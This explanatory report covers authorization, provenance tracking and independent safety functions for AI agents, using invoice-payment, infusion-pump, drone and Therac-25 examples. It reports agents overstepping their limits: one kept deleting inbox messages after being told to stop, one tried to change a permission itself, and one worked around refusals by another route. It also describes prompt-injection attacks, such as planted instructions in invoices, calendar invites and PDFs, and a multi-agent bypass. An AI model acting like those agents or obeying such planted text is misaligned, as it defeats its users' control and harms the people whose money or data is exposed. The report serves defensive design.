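Tallam (2026), who works for Kamiwaza AI, a company that sells AI software to businesses, describes the same problem with information in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*. Two agents may each read a different dataset, and a third may combine them into an answer that reveals something neither dataset would reveal alone. Tallam cites an experiment on an attack that splits a legitimate request into subtasks that are each harmless but together violate security policy. The attack had a 71% success rate across 14 business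 scenarios. That is too few scenarios to estimate how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere, but enough to show that checking each step separately can miss a violation that the steps produce together.

The objection is correct, so the payment system also has to check an action's content and purpose. But attenuation still limits the loss, even if nobody recognises the attack. With the service account's authority, one false record could cost the company €250,000. With tokens for €3,200 each, a fraudster would need 79 approvals to take as much. At the clerk's maximum of 20 payments a day, that would take four days, during which somebody might notice.

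Narrow tokens also cause more refusals. If the printing firm corrects its bill to €3,240 to add a forgotten delivery charge, the token no longer covers it and the clerk has to approve the bill again. Staff who face this several times a day will probably ask for looser tokens. A token for any one invoice from the printing firm, up to €5,000, would avoid most of these interruptions and still exclude the company's other 1,999 suppliers.

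## How the receiving system decides whether to act

A narrow token limits what the AI system can request, but the payment system still has to decide whether to act on a request. The clerk may have approved a bill for work the printing firm never did, or the firm may have moved to another bank since the company last paid it. The company shouldn't leave that decision to the AI system. The model only proposes, as Surapani and colleagues put it, so an output such as "Pay the printing firm €2,600" requests a payment but doesn't authorize it.

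### Checks outside the model

The basic principle is *complete mediation*, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. A system that follows it checks every access to whatever it protects, even if the same caller's last request was fine. For the invoice company, this includes payments under the automatic rule, repeated attempts after an error, and payments that an administrator orders. A single unchecked route, such as a browser with the company's bank login saved in it, defeats the principle.

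Security engineers usually divide the work between two components. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* describes a decision point, which compares a request with explicit rules and returns "permit" or "deny", and an enforcement point, which puts that answer into effect. This lets a company keep its rules in one place while blocking actions in many places.

A developer might instead put the rule in the prompt, such as an instruction to return only invoices that the clerk may pay. The same article describes this as mistaking guidance for enforcement, because a prompt can tell a model what people want but can't guarantee that the model will do it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox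 and did not stop when she told it to.

An agent can exceed its authority even when no one is attacking it. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant that filed requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission itself. The article proposes giving the assistant a connection that can only look up permissions, while a separate service holds the credential for changing them. The application then refuses any attempt by the assistant to change a permission, whatever prompted it.

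Model-level safeguards such as prompts and training are still useful. Surapani and colleagues see them as a first filter, which leaves fewer bad requests for the enforcement point to catch.

### Who holds authority and where information came from

The payment system needs two kinds of history to judge a request, which Surapani and colleagues describe as two graphs. The *delegation graph* records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the *provenance graph* records where information came from and where it went. For the printing firm's bill, authority passes from the company to the clerk, then to the integration and the payment system. Information passes from the invoice's sender to the assistant, then into the record and the payment queue.

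The supplier who sent the invoice appears only in the provenance graph, because suppliers have no authority over the company's account. A successful prompt injection lets someone who only supplied information direct an action as if they had authority.

Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that outside information can inform a decision without granting authority. In their example, a user has approved sending a report to a partner's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, which fills in a detail of what the user approved. But a retrieved document also contains an instruction to copy in Bob. Following it would widen the approval, so someone with the authority to widen it has to agree.

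Surapani and colleagues trace a hypothetical request through both graphs. A user asks an assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to email the user's salary information to an outside address. The assistant proposes to look up the salary and then email it. The enforcement point blocks both steps without needing to recognize the text as malicious, because the user delegated only permission to read the calendar and the proposals came from untrusted text.

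### One decision from request to record

Suppose the printing firm's €2,600 bill arrives with a new bank account on it. The clerk forwards the bill and approves the payment. The payment system could then proceed as follows:

1. Identify the requester and the caller. The clerk is the requester and the integration is the caller. The payment system has to authenticate both, since the integration's credential doesn't show who wanted the payment.
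2. Find the delegated scope. The clerk's approval covers one payment of €2,600 to the printing firm, at the account in the company's supplier records.
3. Check the actual arguments, which are the values filled in on the request. The amount and invoice number match, and the company hasn't paid this invoice before, but the account number is different.
4. Check where the content came from. The new number appears only in the invoice, which anyone could have sent. It is evidence that the firm may have changed banks, but it gives nobody the authority to redirect the money.
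5. Apply the recipient's own policy. The payment system might require an employee to phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before anyone pays into a new account.
6. Ask for approval if needed. The question goes to the person who maintains the supplier records, because the clerk may pay the firm but may not change its account. The screen shows the old account, the new one and the source of the new one.
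7. Record the result. The log includes the requester, the caller, the scope, the values, their sources and the rule that stopped the payment. Neither the assistant nor the integration can edit it.

The payment system could simply refuse at step 3, which would be safe, but a genuine supplier would go unpaid and the clerk might look for a way around the check. The later steps get the question to somebody who can answer it. If the firm confirms the change, that person updates the supplier records and the clerk approves the bill again. The new request then passes step 3 without an override.

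If the invoice is fraudulent, the phone call should reveal it. Until then, the money is safe even if the assistant gave no warning, because the payment system pays only accounts in the supplier records.

The fourth step is hard to put in the right place. Surapani and colleagues compare six possible positions for an enforcement point, from a guard beside the model to a check in the service that carries out the action. Positions closer to the model have more information about the task but are easier to bypass. In the calendar example, a gateway in front of the email service receives a valid token and an outside recipient's address but not the invitation, so it has to either block all outside email or let this message through.

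Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks. At the invoice company, the integration has the invoice but the payment system controls the money, so the integration should send the source of each value with the request. The payment system should hold any request that is missing a source.

### Designs that stop untrusted text from choosing actions

Some agent designs build the provenance check into the agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) explains one called CaMeL, which uses two language models. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the content the tools return, and writes a short program that lays out the steps. A second, quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted content and extracts what the program needs. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check a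 policy before each tool call.

For an invoice, the program might extract the amount and account number, look up the supplier's usual account, and create a payment if the two accounts match or a hold if they don't. Tiny print on the invoice could make the quarantined model return the wrong amount, but it couldn't add a step that emails the supplier list to a stranger, because the planning model wrote the program before either model read the invoice. The print could still affect which of the program's branches runs, so the company would have to make sure every branch is acceptable.

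Microsoft's FIDES is more flexible. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. For readers, FIDES takes the overlap. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both:

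{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also open the variable, but everything in its context then counts as untrusted, and FIDES blocks later actions that require a trusted context, such as payments. CaMeL's planning model can't open the variable, so it can't revise its plan after seeing what a document says.

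FIDES also allows a compromise in which the model learns only a yes or no from the untrusted text. Costa and colleagues reason that a single bit is unlikely to carry a prompt injection. Zhou and Zhang object that one bit can still settle an important question, such as whether somebody has approved a confidential draft for release. The invoice assistant's warning flag is such a bit, because the automatic rule relies on it. Even a one-bit answer therefore needs a check on whether its source was entitled to give it.

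### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack messaging work. They assumed an attacker who knew the agent's tools and planted instructions in data the agent would read. Against an unprotected agent running GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. None succeeded against FIDES, although the benchmark's automatic scoring counted three, which the researchers rejected after checking them by hand. With its policy checks turned off, FIDES let 21 attacks through, so hiding the untrusted text was not enough.

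This protection reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Type of task | Unprotected agent | Same agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The middle column shows that policy checks alone also stopped every attack, but without the variables the agent completed far fewer tasks in three of the four areas. Part of FIDES's drop in task completion came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

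A better model still won't complete all the banking tasks under FIDES, because many of them tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as to schedule a payment, and FIDES blocks this on purpose. An invoice company needs to pay bills, but it can set separate rules for each part of an action. For example, FIDES can require a message's recipient to come from a trusted source while letting the text depend on untrusted data. For payments, the account could come from the supplier records and the amount from the invoice, up to the clerk's limit.

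The protection can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents that each used CaMeL and asked the first to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept this instruction away from their planning models. But the first agent then pasted the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and sent the email.

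The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The invoice company's payment queue could separate the two in the same way, with the clerk's request in one field and the contents of the invoice in others.

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

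A company may still need a design like CaMeL, even though GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark doesn't include the strongest attacks, and that in large-scale testing, attacks that adapt to their target have succeeded at least sometimes against every frontier model evaluated. Zero successes in 949 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, the top of their 95% confidence interval. At that rate, someone who sent 250 malicious invoices would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.996²⁵⁰), if the attempts were independent. A company might accept this risk for email summaries but probably not for large payments.

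Zhou and Zhang's survey includes two other designs from 2026 that apply the idea in new settings. SPIDES carries labels from parts of a web page through to an agent's clicks and typing. APPA uses isolated branches so that an agent can continue working when the rules block its current path.

### Decisions based on wrong facts

All of these designs depend on correct information about each request. Surapani and colleagues warn that if the surrounding software can't reliably supply facts such as a request's purpose, the decision point will either refuse too many requests or rely on descriptions from the model it is supposed to restrain.

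Labels can also be wrong. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting, based on developers' descriptions of them. On 100 tools it hadn't seen, chosen to include difficult cases, its labels exactly matched the human labels for 69% and got the main action right for 90%. If the program confidently labels a tool that deletes files as one that reads them, the user's rule about deletion won't apply. Yan didn't test descriptions written to mislead the program.

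A partial remedy is to take facts from the systems that hold them and to treat missing facts as unknown. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that records the calls an agent makes and ignores the agent's own account of them. It returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. In the version they tested, the enforcement point blocks both violations and unknowns.

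At the invoice company, a payment whose account number has no recorded source would count as unknown, so somebody would have to review it. This check doesn't help if the supplier records are already wrong. If a fraudster got a false account into them a year ago, payments to that account would pass every check, so changes to supplier records need stricter approval than ordinary payments.

### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

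The payments for the printing firm's 20 false bills of €4,900 were each permitted, but they added up to one the company would refuse. The same can happen with files. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

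Solutions are weakest at limiting the combined effect of actions that are each permitted separately. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of security mechanisms against seven requirements, and this was the only requirement that no family met more than partially.

Tracking how files and data derive from one another helps with cases like report.csv. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The tests used prepared scenarios with known restrictions, so the monitor would probably miss more in a company whose rules are vague or unwritten.

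For money, a running total is simpler. If the payment system holds any bill that takes a supplier above €10,000 in 30 days, the first two of the printing firm's false bills go through, but the third, which would bring the total to €14,700, waits for a second person to review it. This reduces the possible loss before that review from €98,000 to €9,800. The payment system must check the total and reserve the new amount in one indivisible step, as Zhou and Zhang recommend for shared limits. Otherwise, two bills that arrive together could both pass against the old total.

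No similar counter exists for what an agent can infer by combining data from several sources. A company can prohibit the combinations it has thought of, but it can't list every possible one.

### Approving one exact action

When the rules can't settle a request, a person must decide, and the approval should cover only what that person saw. In Biometric Update's example, an employee wants to view a dashboard. When she confirms, the software records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. The approval expires if unused. If the connection fails after the agent submits the request, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. A different dashboard or level of access needs a new confirmation.

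The agent must not be able to approve its own actions. For riskier ones, the article recommends a confirmation that the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or face check on the employee's device.

SC Media's *After the identity fix* proposes a related check for actions nobody requested. In its example, a user asks for a summary of a PDF, and hidden text in the PDF makes the agent change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset, all with valid credentials. It suggests that software outside the model sign a record of the user's request and the operation it calls for, and that each tool refuse any other operation, which would stop the password reset. But a record that lists only "payment" would also match a payment to a fraudster's account, so the record has to include the account and the amount.

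The same article recommends splitting high-impact actions into a draft and a commit. The assistant may prepare a payment, but a separate step compares the draft with the approval just before the money moves. If the account number has changed since the clerk approved the payment, the approval no longer applies.

### How often people approve what they should refuse

An approval that names one exact action does little good if nobody reads it. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 agent actions each, half of them unsafe. Four groups of 20 saw different screens:

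| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool and values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

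More information was clearly associated with fewer unsafe approvals. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the last two screens was a 7.9-point reduction, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions in a session of only about 20 minutes.

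Yan studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who judged every action separately let through about 40% of these. Another group set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending and deleting, and let through about 60%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when the agent asked. Some may have approved because they liked the agent's extra work, not because they were careless.

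In practice, users sometimes turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, one showed the command to run a script but not what the script would do. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes damage.

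Software shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. One participant refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. A refusal therefore has to apply to the result. If a person refuses a payment, for example, the payment system has to block that payment whichever tool requests it next.

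Asking less often would leave people more time for each question. Reviewing the service account's daily maximum of 400 payments at 33 seconds each would take a clerk about 3.7 hours. If the payment system asked only about new accounts, unusual amounts and missing sources, perhaps ten payments a day would need a decision, and the clerk could spend several minutes on each.

Provenance tracking can help a system choose which questions to ask a person. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, a successor to FIDES in which the planning model is given the security rules and tries to avoid steps that need approval. Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten tasks, the person answers one question instead of ten. On AgentDojo, FIDES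 needed up to 1.9 times as many human decisions as Prudentia, and Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks with no human help.

Kolluri and colleagues counted the decisions a person would have to make and assumed the person would approve. They didn't test whether real people would notice a bad email. A wrong answer also matters more when the person is vouching for data. If a clerk vouches for an invoice without noticing the tiny print, the planning model can read the print as trusted text, and the clerk won't be asked separately about each action the print causes.

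## Safety functions that do not depend on the AI system

An action can pass every authorization check and still be dangerous, because authorized people make mistakes. Suppose the hospital that connected its fluid-recommending software to an infusion pump now has a doctor approve each recommendation. A nurse enters an 8 kg child's weight as 80 kg, so the software recommends 120 ml an hour, which would suit an adult, instead of the 32 ml the child needs. The doctor is busy and approves it. The order passes the authorization check because the doctor is entitled to give it, and the pump gives the child almost four times the right amount.

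The order would fail if the hospital had limited the pumps on its infants' ward to 60 ml an hour. Engineers call such a limit a *safety function*. It keeps equipment in a safe state, or returns it to one, regardless of who gave the order or how good the software behind it is.

### Control and protection in industrial plants

Chemical plants have long separated control from protection. Suppose a reactor normally runs at 150°C. The control system holds it there by constantly adjusting the cooling water. The protection system has its own thermometer, logic and valve, and it cuts off the feed if the temperature reaches 180°C, regardless of what the control system is doing.

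Two international standards govern this arrangement. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group, explains that plants normally separate control and safety systems to reduce common-cause and systematic failures. In a common-cause failure, one event, such as the loss of a shared power supply, disables both systems. A systematic failure comes from a design mistake, so it recurs whenever the same conditions do. The Association wrote its guidance because manufacturers were selling increasingly integrated control and safety products, and buyers needed to know whether the two systems were still separate enough.

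Putting the two systems in separate enclosures does not make them independent. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends diverse technology and independent utilities as well as physical separation. A relief valve is an example of diverse technology, because the pressure itself pushes it open and a software error can't keep it shut.

IEC 61508 also grades safety functions by how often they fail when needed. A function at safety integrity level 1 fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands. The range is 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 at level 2, and 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 at level 3. Under IEC 61511, a plant may count on an ordinary control system to reduce a risk by at most a factor of ten, unless the system was built to the safety standards. The same limit would apply to an AI controller not built to those standards, however well it ran the plant.

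### Run-time assurance

*Run-time assurance* applies the same division to software that is too complex to verify. A simple monitor checks the complex controller while it runs and switches control to a simple backup before the system becomes unsafe. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but can treat the controller as a black box.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that building safety functions outside the AI system is often a better use of effort than trying to make the AI itself safe. Constraints that make an AI system easier to verify also tend to make it less capable, which defeats the purpose of using it. If the AI is treated as a black box, it matters little whether it continues to learn while it operates.

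A monitor can check the AI system's commands or the state of the equipment. If it checks commands, it will reject any that its rules don't identify as safe, including some that are better than those rules would produce. If it checks the state, such as a temperature or a speed, it can let the AI system operate without interference until shortly before a failure, provided the state changes slowly enough. An infusion pump's monitor has to check commands, because fluid is hard to remove from a patient once it has been delivered.

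Winther and Fredriksen describe two ways of adding AI to an existing plant. In one, the plant has independent protection, and the old controller can stay as a backup. A monitor returns control to the old controller when the AI performs badly. The protection system still handles safety, so the monitor only prevents needless shutdowns. The owner has to show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the protection system.

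A plant without independent protection depends much more on the monitor. The owner has to show that the monitor detects trouble and hands control to the old controller in time, that the old controller can recover the plant from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can block the recovery.

A winged drone might have two kinds of limit. A stall margin keeps it from flying too slowly for its wings to hold it up, and exclusion zones keep it out of places it must not enter. A monitor can enforce both limits without knowing anything about the drone's mission.

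Suppose the drone stalls at 15 metres per second in level flight and the monitor requires a 20% margin, or 18 m/s. When the drone banks into a turn, its wings also have to pull it sideways, and the stall speed rises:

stall speed in a turn = 15 / √(cos φ)

Here φ is the bank angle. At 60° the stall speed is 21.2 m/s, so the drone needs 25.5 m/s to keep its margin. A monitor with a fixed limit of 18 m/s would let it stall in a steep turn.

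The exclusion zone needs a margin as well, because the drone can't turn on the spot. The radius of its turn is:

radius = v² / (g × tan φ)

where v is the speed and g is 9.8 m/s². At 25 m/s and a 30° bank, the radius is about 110 metres. If the drone is flying straight at the boundary, the monitor has to intervene at least that far away, with some extra distance for position errors and delays. A 60° bank would shorten the turn to 37 metres, but the drone would then be flying too slowly to keep its stall margin. The engineers therefore have to work out the two limits together.

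### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with an electron beam or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a far stronger beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. The strong beam was dangerous if it fired when the target wasn't there. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this independently of the software. The manufacturer, AECL, decided not to carry all of them over to the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

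In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The screen showed the right treatment, but the patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. The machine then paused with the message "Malfunction 54". The operator, who was used to such interruptions, pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

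The Therac-20's software contained the same error as the Therac-25's. After the accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found that the Therac-20 there blew fuses when students entered settings in unusual ways. Its protective circuits had been stopping the beam. The two machines come close to a controlled comparison, since the same error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 but caused fatal injuries on the Therac-25, which lacked independent protection.

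AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. Correcting the software error found at Tyler wouldn't have made the machine safe. In January 1987, a different error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. The software skipped a position check whenever a counter read zero. It added one to the counter on every pass through a setup routine, but the counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. AECL's eventual corrections included an independent hardware shutdown, which didn't depend on anyone having found every software error.

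### Glucose monitors, dosing controllers and insulin pumps

US rules for automated insulin dosing take a more careful approach to connected devices. In 2018 and 2019, FDA created separate categories for the three parts of such a system: a glucose monitor, a controller that calculates doses, and a pump that delivers them. Each part has to meet requirements of its own, so parts from different companies can work together. The requirements are in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and they cover both the device and its connections:

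| Device | What its maker must show about the device itself | What its maker must show about its connections |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated continuous glucose monitor | Accuracy in a clinical study, across the whole measuring range and the life of the sensor | Secure, reliable transmission, without gaps that would stop a connected device from doing its job |
| Interoperable automated glycemic controller | Suitable clinical performance in the people who will use it | Specifications for the monitors and pumps it may work with, and safe treatment if a connection fails |
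| Alternate controller enabled pump | Accurate delivery under real conditions | Safe operation when it receives values outside its specified limits, and a safe fallback, such as a preset rate, if the connection fails |

The pump's requirements come closest to a safety function that doesn't depend on the AI system. The pump's maker can't assume that the controller will always send sensible commands or stay connected. The hospital's fluid software and pump have no comparable arrangement, because nobody evaluated either for this connection.

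The pump can still deliver a dose that is within its limits but wrong for the patient. If the monitor reads 250 mg/dL when the patient's blood glucose is 90, the controller orders extra insulin, and the pump can't detect the mistake because it has no glucose sensor. The rules therefore set strict accuracy requirements for the monitor. In the adult study, for example, no reading above 180 may correspond to a true value below 70. This makes the most dangerous errors unlikely, but the controller and the pump still depend on one sensor.

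### When the limiter reads the same bad data

The cost of such a dependence is easy to underestimate. Suppose 1% of the fluid software's recommendations are unsafe, and a limiter in the pump misses 0.1% of the unsafe ones. If the two fail independently, the share of recommendations that are unsafe and get through is:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

In a hospital with 400 recommendations a day, that is one every 250 days.

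Independence also greatly reduces the testing needed. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 times, engineers need about 300,000 tests without a failure. If they test the parts separately, they need about 300 to show that the software fails less than 1% of the time and about 3,000 to show that the limiter misses less than 0.1%. Engineers can multiply these two rates to get the rate for the whole system only if the failures are independent.

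Now suppose the limiter allows 5 ml per kilogram an hour and takes the weight from the patient's record. With the correct weight of 8 kg, it would allow 40 ml and block the order for 120. But the record has 80 kg, so the limiter allows 400 ml and the order goes through. If 5% of unsafe recommendations come from bad data that also blinds the limiter in this way, the rate becomes:

0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 0.00051, or about 1 in 1,960

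That is some 50 times worse, or one unsafe infusion about every five days. A better limiter barely helps:

| Unsafe recommendations that also blind the limiter | Share of the others that the limiter misses | Recommendations that are unsafe and get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,960 |
| 5% | None | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 9,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 50,000 |

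Making the limiter perfect apart from the shared errors would only improve the rate from 1 in 1,960 to 1 in 2,000, whereas reducing the shared errors from 5% to 1% would improve it more than fourfold.

The 5% is an assumption, and a hospital would struggle to measure the real figure. If its engineers sent the limiter 10,000 unsafe orders for patients whose weights were correct, they would find about ten misses and no shared errors. To find those, they would have to put wrong weights into the records on purpose. It is simpler to give the limiter its own source of information, such as a scale in the bed, or to use a limit that needs no patient data, such as the ward's 60 ml an hour.

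### Monitors that share the AI's weaknesses

A monitor can share more than bad data with an AI system. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), compares three kinds of monitor. An environment monitor checks whether the AI's inputs are within the range it was designed for. A health monitor checks for signs of uncertainty inside the AI. A behaviour monitor checks the AI's outputs against fixed bounds.

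Environment monitors work well for a quantity such as temperature, but deciding whether a photograph resembles an AI system's training images is much harder. A monitor that does this has to learn from the same data, so it has many of the same problems. Health monitors are usually part of the AI or depend on its outputs. Adelard warns against treating an AI system's "confidence value" as a probability or using it in reliability calculations, so a hospital shouldn't enter the fluid software's own confidence score as the limiter's 0.1%.

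Behaviour monitors can be the most independent, but they may still need to know what is happening around the equipment. Winther and Fredriksen give the example of a car that uses AI for smooth driving and simpler technology for safety. Radar or lidar with fixed rules could prevent collisions, and a cable under the road could keep the car in its lane. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) is less optimistic, pointing out that in many systems, including self-driving cars, it is difficult to build a guard that perceives its surroundings without AI.

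The cable supports their point, since installing it would mean digging up the roads. A hospital pump or a chemical reactor is easier to guard because an ordinary sensor can measure the dangerous quantity. Where a guard does need AI, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend protecting it with layers of simpler or different systems, the last of which is conventional engineering. Each layer helps only to the extent that it fails on different occasions from the others.

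### Harms without a measurable bound

A limiter also protects only against dangers that somebody has thought of in advance and given it a way to measure. The ward's cap would stop 120 ml an hour, but it wouldn't stop 32 ml an hour of the wrong fluid. It also wouldn't help a child who needed 32 ml an hour and got 5, because it only sets a maximum. The hospital could add a minimum rate and a barcode check on the bag to cover these two cases.

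Some harms have no such quantity. When the printing firm bills the invoice company for work it never did, the amount and the account number are normal. No sensor can determine whether a letter is defamatory or whether a summary leaves out an essential fact. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) describes such failures as plausible but wrong and expects them to go unnoticed until they start to harm other systems. It therefore rates an AI system with a minor effect on safety as low risk if ordinary monitors can detect its failures and medium risk if they can't. For a system with a significant effect, the corresponding ratings are medium and high.

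Safety functions that do not depend on the AI are more promising when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Adelard suggests that AI could propose a design or a sequence of actions, and that conventional software could test the proposal in a simulation before anyone uses it. The AI could then be wrong most of the time and still be useful, as long as the simulation is accurate.

### Unneeded interventions

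Strict limits also block safe actions. The ward's cap of 60 ml an hour would be dangerous for a child in shock, who might need 80 ml within ten minutes, a rate of 480 ml an hour. The hospital could let a doctor override the cap, but the software must not be able to use the override, and the doctor should have to reweigh the child first.

False alarms quickly outnumber real ones when danger is rare. Of the hospital's 400 recommendations a day, 4 are unsafe. A limiter that catches nearly all of these but also blocks 2% of the 396 safe ones will produce about 4 justified alarms and 8 false ones. For this reason, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight other agencies from seven countries, advises operators to compare false positives with the rate of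 true ones. It warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

Frequent needless shutdowns can make a system less safe. Winther and Fredriksen treat needless shutdowns as a problem of reliability, not safety, and prefer them to accidents, which is right for a single shutdown. But the Therac-25 operator in Tyler had learned from frequent interruptions to press the key and continue. Adelard notes that an AI system with many false positives can increase risk by putting stress on operators and other plant systems, even if it has no safety role.

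Shutting down isn't always safe. A reactor can usually stop its feed, but a drone can't shut down in mid-air, and a person with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long. When a system can't safely shut down, its backup has to keep working, so the backup needs as much verification as the monitor.

### Current guidance for plants and nuclear sites

CISA's voluntary guidance is the most direct about language models. It concludes that they almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial environments, because they can invent false information and may not be reliable enough. It also advises operators to send data from the plant's network to the AI system instead of giving the system permanent access, and to make sure that every AI-enabled process can revert to conventional automation or manual control.

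UK nuclear regulators have no fixed list of permitted technologies, but the owner of a site has to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), reports on discussions with industry about two uses of AI to analyse images, such as looking for defects in radiographs. ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would conflict with existing regulation. It noted that the wider system often needs protection in case the AI fails, and it recommended strict controls at first, which operators could relax as they learn how often the AI is wrong. The report isn't a formal regulatory position, and in some of the cases other steps in the work already limited the consequences of an AI error.

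The international standards are less settled. The IEC catalogue lists a complete set of IEC 61511 published in June 2026 (IEC, 2026), but IEC 61508 is still in its second edition. The 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). According to IEC, the draft of Part 2 for that edition adds requirements on common-cause failures.

The draft's scope also includes two classes of AI software, according to BSI, the British standards body. Existing safety methods are sufficient for class I. Class II needs additional methods, which a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to provide. The part of that specification with worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

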